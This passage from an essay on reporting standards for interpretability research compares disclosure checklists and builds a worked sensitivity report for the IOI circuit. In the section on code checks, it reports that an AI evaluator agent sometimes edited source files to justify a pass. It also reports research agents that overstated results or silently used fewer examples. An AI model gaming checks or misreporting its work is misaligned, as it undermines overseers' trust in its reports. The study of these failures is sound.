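Gurnee and colleagues tested many alternatives and said which of their choices they couldn't fully justify, but they had no agreed format. Without one, reviewers have no standard list of tests to ask for, and readers can't easily compare one paper's tests with another's. Lin and Liu, Joshi and colleagues, and Asiaee have each written a short list of things a paper should disclose. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call instead for guidelines that researchers write together and keep revising.

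### What the proposals ask for

After their audit of published papers, Lin and Liu proposed five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that is supposed to lead from the measurements to the claim.
3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
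4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu want the large machine learning conferences to add these requirements to their submission checklists. A researcher can satisfy the fourth just by describing a damaging result, without looking for one. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and Liu ask researchers to test or stress at least one core assumption, which seems a better minimum.

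Joshi and colleagues offer a form with seven items. The researcher writes down her estimand, the level of evidence her method provides (association, intervention or counterfactual), and the level her claim needs. If the claim needs a higher level than the method provides, she adds experiments or weakens the wording. She then lists the explanations she hasn't ruled out, the choices she varied, and the models, prompts and tasks to which the result applies. The levels are the weakest part of the form. The form gives interchange interventions as an example of counterfactual evidence, but the paper's coding rules classify DAS swaps as interventions. A researcher can avoid this problem by describing exactly what she swapped.

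Asiaee lists four items, all about measurement. Researchers state the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score. They report a confidence sequence as well as a point estimate. If they concentrated on likely failures, they explain how they reweighted the results. If they scanned many components, they correct for the number of tests or warn readers that the intervals are optimistic. Researchers could do all this with a single intervention distribution, but Asiaee recommends in his discussion reporting results for several, including weak and strong ones.

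Lan and colleagues want an online platform rather than a finished list. Researchers could use it to post replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and to debate proposed guidelines on pages that stay open to revision. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false.

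Lan and colleagues motivate their proposed platform with two peer-reviewed studies of how networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The studies reached contradictory conclusions, and it took a third study to show that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't recruited its users. Their example guideline lists ten steps for auditing an activation patching study.

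| Item | Lin and Liu | Joshi and colleagues | Asiaee | Lan and colleagues (ten steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Exact quantity measured | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Assumptions or rival explanations | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Results under other choices | Optional | Names the choices only | No | Yes |
| Intervals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correction for many tests | No | No | Yes | No |
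| Limits of the claim | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Code, prompts and random seeds | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alternatives fixed in advance | No | No | No | No |
| Count of failed and discarded runs | No | No | No | No |

All four groups agree that a score needs some account of what it measures. The lists otherwise overlap less than expected, but they could be combined with little conflict. The lists' omission of the last two rows is serious, because a researcher could complete every list after trying thirty alternatives and reporting only the ten that went well. Lan and colleagues come closest to addressing this, because they mention preregistered metrics in an example and want their platform to collect negative results.

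### Does the code do what the paper says?

A researcher can also fill in every item of a sensitivity report honestly and be wrong about what her code did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the write-up. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people. Over 90 percent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results.

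These rates don't measure how often published papers fail. AI agents did two thirds of the projects, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three evaluation runs. Some of the failures were coding errors that the research agents soon fixed.

One agent repeated the IOI study and concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. Another agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. The smaller sample made the result look worse, so the agent probably wasn't cherry-picking, but nobody could have reproduced the number from the report. In one human-written project, the code for two of the reported experiments was missing.

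The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80 percent of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from seeing or running the code, agreement fell to about 45 percent. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average. The evaluator usually took less than half an hour for a project by an AI agent and about an hour for one by people. But the three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them judged each project. In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to them.

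Code can run without errors and still compute an unsuitable score. Lan and colleagues imagine auditors checking a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors reproduce the patching results but notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little or no effect.

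For example, suppose the model has three possible outputs, "urgent", "non-urgent" and an irrelevant word, each with a logit of 2 and so a probability of 33 percent. A patch lowers the irrelevant word's logit to 0. The probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" both rise to 47 percent, so the model still favours neither. In the imagined audit, the auditors decide that clinicians can't rely on the study until the researchers repeat it with a better metric.

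### A model report for the IOI circuit

A sensitivity report starts with a claim that could fail. For the IOI circuit, the claim might be that 26 attention heads, on their own, keep more than half of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name. The original test gave 87 percent. The claim holds under an alternative modelling assumption if this figure stays above 50 percent.

The table uses results from Wang and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda, and Asiaee. "Not tested" means that these studies give no figure for that check. Figures with ± are Asiaee's 95 percent intervals, and the others are point estimates or ranges.

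| Assumption in the original test | Alternatives tried | Result | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables: whole attention heads are the right units | For name position only, all of layer 8's heads together instead of one at a time | IIA of about 48% together, 0% for every single head | Not tested for the whole circuit |
| Graph: these 26 heads | A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name | About as faithful as the full circuit | Yes, but other circuits also pass |
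| | Restoring 3 or 13 heads in corrupted runs | Recovery of 0.964 ± 0.005 and 0.972 ± 0.005 | |
| Ablation: averages over same-template prompts, node by node | Resampling, ablating edges, ablating at every position | From below 0% to above 100% | No |
| Corrupted prompts: three unrelated names | For the S-Inhibition Heads only, random noise or a replaced name | Restoring them recovers 49% after noise, 104% after replacement | Not tested for the whole circuit |
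| Metric: ratio of the average logit gaps | Average of the separate ratios | Higher than with the original metric | Yes for this change; accuracy and probability not tested |

The claim fails because of the ablation row. A narrower claim that specifies the ablation would still hold, as would the claim that some small sets of heads can restore most of the behaviour. Two of the five assumptions have no test for the circuit as a whole, even though it is among the most studied circuits.

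The report should also limit the claim to prompts from the original 15 templates, because Rai and colleagues found that circuits for one kind of IOI prompt didn't fully transfer to others.

The table omits another result because it was posted only as a comment under a blog post. According to Lan and colleagues, a researcher rechecked the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher warned that the numbers were hard to interpret. This is a decent argument for the platform, since most people who read the 2022 paper will never see the comment.

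Anyone writing this report now knows most of the results, including which threshold the circuit would pass, so the table can illustrate the format but isn't a fair test of the circuit.

A section on assumptions could easily become boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. "We assume that the circuit is complete" would fit any circuit paper and tell readers nothing. A useful entry connects the assumption to a result: "We assumed that no other heads would take over from the Name Mover Heads. This was false, since removing all of them lowered the logit gap by only 5 percent." Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish useful entries from boilerplate. A table helps because reviewers can see which cells are empty.

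Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no checklists force a choice even when the evidence is mixed. For example, the metric row above is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, so the last column needs room for a short explanation.

### An abstract sentence with its conditions

Here is an invented sentence of a familiar kind: "We reverse-engineer the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects." "The circuit" suggests uniqueness, "uses" suggests necessity, and "identify indirect objects" covers far more English than 15 templates. The evidence supports something more like this:

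"We tested 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small on prompts from 15 templates. We left the MLPs intact and set every other head to its average over prompts with the same template but unrelated names. The 26 heads kept 87 percent of the average logit gap between the two names. With other ablations, this figure ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent."

If the abstract has no room for this, a shorter version can keep the most important conditions and leave the details for the main text: "On prompts from 15 templates, 26 heads can largely reproduce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name under one form of mean ablation, but not under every ablation." Both versions are less exciting than the original, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a paper with a narrower, clearly limited claim contributes more than one that goes beyond its evidence.

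### Who chooses the alternatives?

An alternative belongs in the table if it measures the same estimand and a competent researcher could reasonably have chosen it. People will disagree about what is reasonable. Mahale took his options from published software, and Steegen and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier papers by the researchers they were checking. Using either source makes it harder to pick only easy alternatives. But software may leave out newer methods such as optimal ablation, and earlier papers may use bad ones.

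As a practical compromise, the researcher can draft the list, with a reason or citation for each option, and then show it to someone outside the project, ideally someone who doubts the claim. The reviewer can add options and object to others, and the researcher runs the disputed ones but reports them separately. For the IOI circuit, people would probably dispute zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues rejected. Miller and colleagues think it suits a broader claim, that the circuit also determines whether the model outputs a name. That claim should have its own table.

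Lan and colleagues want the wider community to debate these lists in public, so that standards don't depend on authorities whose reasons nobody can inspect. This could work well for common methods such as activation patching, because the dozens of papers that use it could share one list. A new method would still need its own list.

Some researchers think any formal standard is premature. They have a point about standards that prescribe particular methods. An early standard might have required everyone to corrupt prompts with random noise, a method that Zhang and Nanda later recommended avoiding where possible.

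But a requirement to disclose choices leaves researchers free to change them. Lin and Liu reply that they only want researchers to state the assumptions their own interventions already need. Lan and colleagues favour minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and say that nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tested in practice. One of their precedents is MIAME, a 2001 standard for microarray experiments in biology. It sets out the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results.

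### Fixing the list and counting the failures

The researcher should write down the claim, the alternatives and the rule for deciding whether the claim survives before she sees the results, and publish a dated copy, as Mahale did. Otherwise she may find a good reason to leave out whichever alternative went badly for the claim.

This is harder for exploratory work, because interpretability researchers often don't know what they will claim until they have spent weeks looking at the network. A researcher can divide her prompts in two, explore freely with one half, write down her claim and her list of alternatives, and then test them on the other half. If she later thinks of a better alternative, she can add it and label it as a late addition.

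Preregistration doesn't stop a researcher from choosing alternatives she expects to pass, which is another reason to involve a sceptic. It also doesn't guarantee that she will follow the plan. Bai and colleagues found that the code didn't match the plan in 23.3 percent of the projects they evaluated.

A sensitivity report should list failed runs in a separate column or sentence. Suppose that, of 20 planned specifications, 12 support the claim, 3 contradict it and 5 crash. The claim is then supported by 80 percent of the completed runs and 60 percent of the planned runs. Readers need both figures and the reasons for the crashes, since if all five crashed under the same ablation, the claim may never have been tested under it. The report should also separate crashes from runs that finished without finding a circuit, because finding no circuit may be evidence about the model.

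A sensitivity report should also mention small failures. In one of the projects that Bai and colleagues evaluated, a human judge criticised a research agent for switching to a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only if the original model failed to load, and a sentence explaining this in the project's report would have prevented the misunderstanding.

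### A few checks or a full grid?

For the five assumptions in the IOI table, a researcher could plan 20 specifications:

- the original analysis
- three alternatives for each assumption, changed one at a time, which makes 15
- four combinations of changes that seem likely to interact, such as resampling together with ablating edges

A researcher needs 738 interventions to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, so 20 specifications take 14,760. If she wants 95 percent confidence in all 20 intervals at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the number per specification to 1,337.

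| Plan | Interventions for each specification | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 specifications, separate intervals | 738 | 14,760 |
| 20 specifications, all intervals valid together | 1,337 | 26,740 |
| All 23,520 combinations in Mahale's original grid | 738 | 17,357,760 |

Each intervention may need up to three model runs: one on the base input, one on the source input and one with the swap. Reusing saved activations can reduce this number. If every specification needs a new circuit search, the searches may take more compute than the tests. Still, 14,760 interventions is a modest number for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

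Far fewer tests can also be enough when a score is clearly above the threshold. With betting confidence sequences, Asiaee needed only 110 tests to show that restoring three heads recovers at least 90 percent of the IOI behaviour. Scores close to the threshold require more tests. To show recovery of at least 95 percent, Asiaee needed 357 tests for a 13-head circuit that scored 0.972, and 1,545 for a 7-head circuit that scored 0.959.

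For most papers, a few well-chosen checks seem sufficient. A full grid makes more sense when the model is small, when many choices may interact, or when other people will rely on the claim, as with a circuit submitted to a regulator as evidence. Mahale's acceptance rule needs a grid because it depends on the share of all specifications that agree. If a researcher picks 20 specifications to find weaknesses, she shouldn't report the share that agree as a measure of the claim's general stability, because they weren't chosen to represent what other analysts would do.

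### Does a useful tool need any of this?

Lin and Liu's requirements cover only papers that use causal language. This is their reply to people who see interpretability as engineering and think that standards from causal science don't apply, since an engineer can avoid the requirements by describing her results more modestly. Doing so is somewhat harder than this reply suggests, because an engineer wants to know things like whether activating a feature reduces refusals, and to say that it does is to make a causal claim.

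There is some evidence that engineers already word their claims more carefully. Joshi and colleagues found that 35 percent of claims in the average applied paper were worded more strongly than the method supported, compared with 64 percent in the average paper on circuit discovery. The samples were small, with 7 applied papers and 16 on circuits, but the difference makes sense because people who report how well a system performs have less need for words like "encodes".

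In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued more broadly for pragmatism. In Joshi and colleagues' summary, researchers should choose measurable proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by results on those tasks. Researchers then avoid relying on internal measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error, which may reveal little about what the model has learned.

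The best argument for this view is that people can benefit from a tool without knowing why it works. Suppose a company uses a probe to detect harmful requests, and it catches 95 out of 100 in realistic tests with few false alarms. A second probe has a carefully tested causal explanation but catches only 80. The company should use the first one. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite evidence that interpreted concepts have helped chess grandmasters improve and that steering can make a model refuse requests. If thousands of circuits can fit even a tiny network, demanding the one true explanation might stop useful work for no benefit. The computing time for a sensitivity report could also go towards more realistic tests.

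Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. The first probe might detect harmful intent, or it might detect a few violent words that appear in most harmful requests. Either way, it would score 95 out of 100 on the original test. If users learn to avoid those words, the probe will still work if it detects intent, but will miss nearly every harmful request if it detects the words. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures of this general kind, including SAE probes that failed on new types of data and knowledge edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

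A pragmatist can answer that the proxy task was too narrow and that the company should also have tested reworded requests. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Joshi and colleagues say that causal theory makes such failures predictable, but researchers can also find them by testing on a wider range of data. The company needs a test that distinguishes between the explanations that matter for its purpose, and it can run one without proving that either explanation is unique.

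Joshi and colleagues also accept that different uses need different amounts of certainty. They suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within it. So a sensitivity report for a practical tool can leave out the question of uniqueness, but it should have rows for the changes that will occur in use, such as reworded requests, new kinds of users, stronger steering and the next version of the model.
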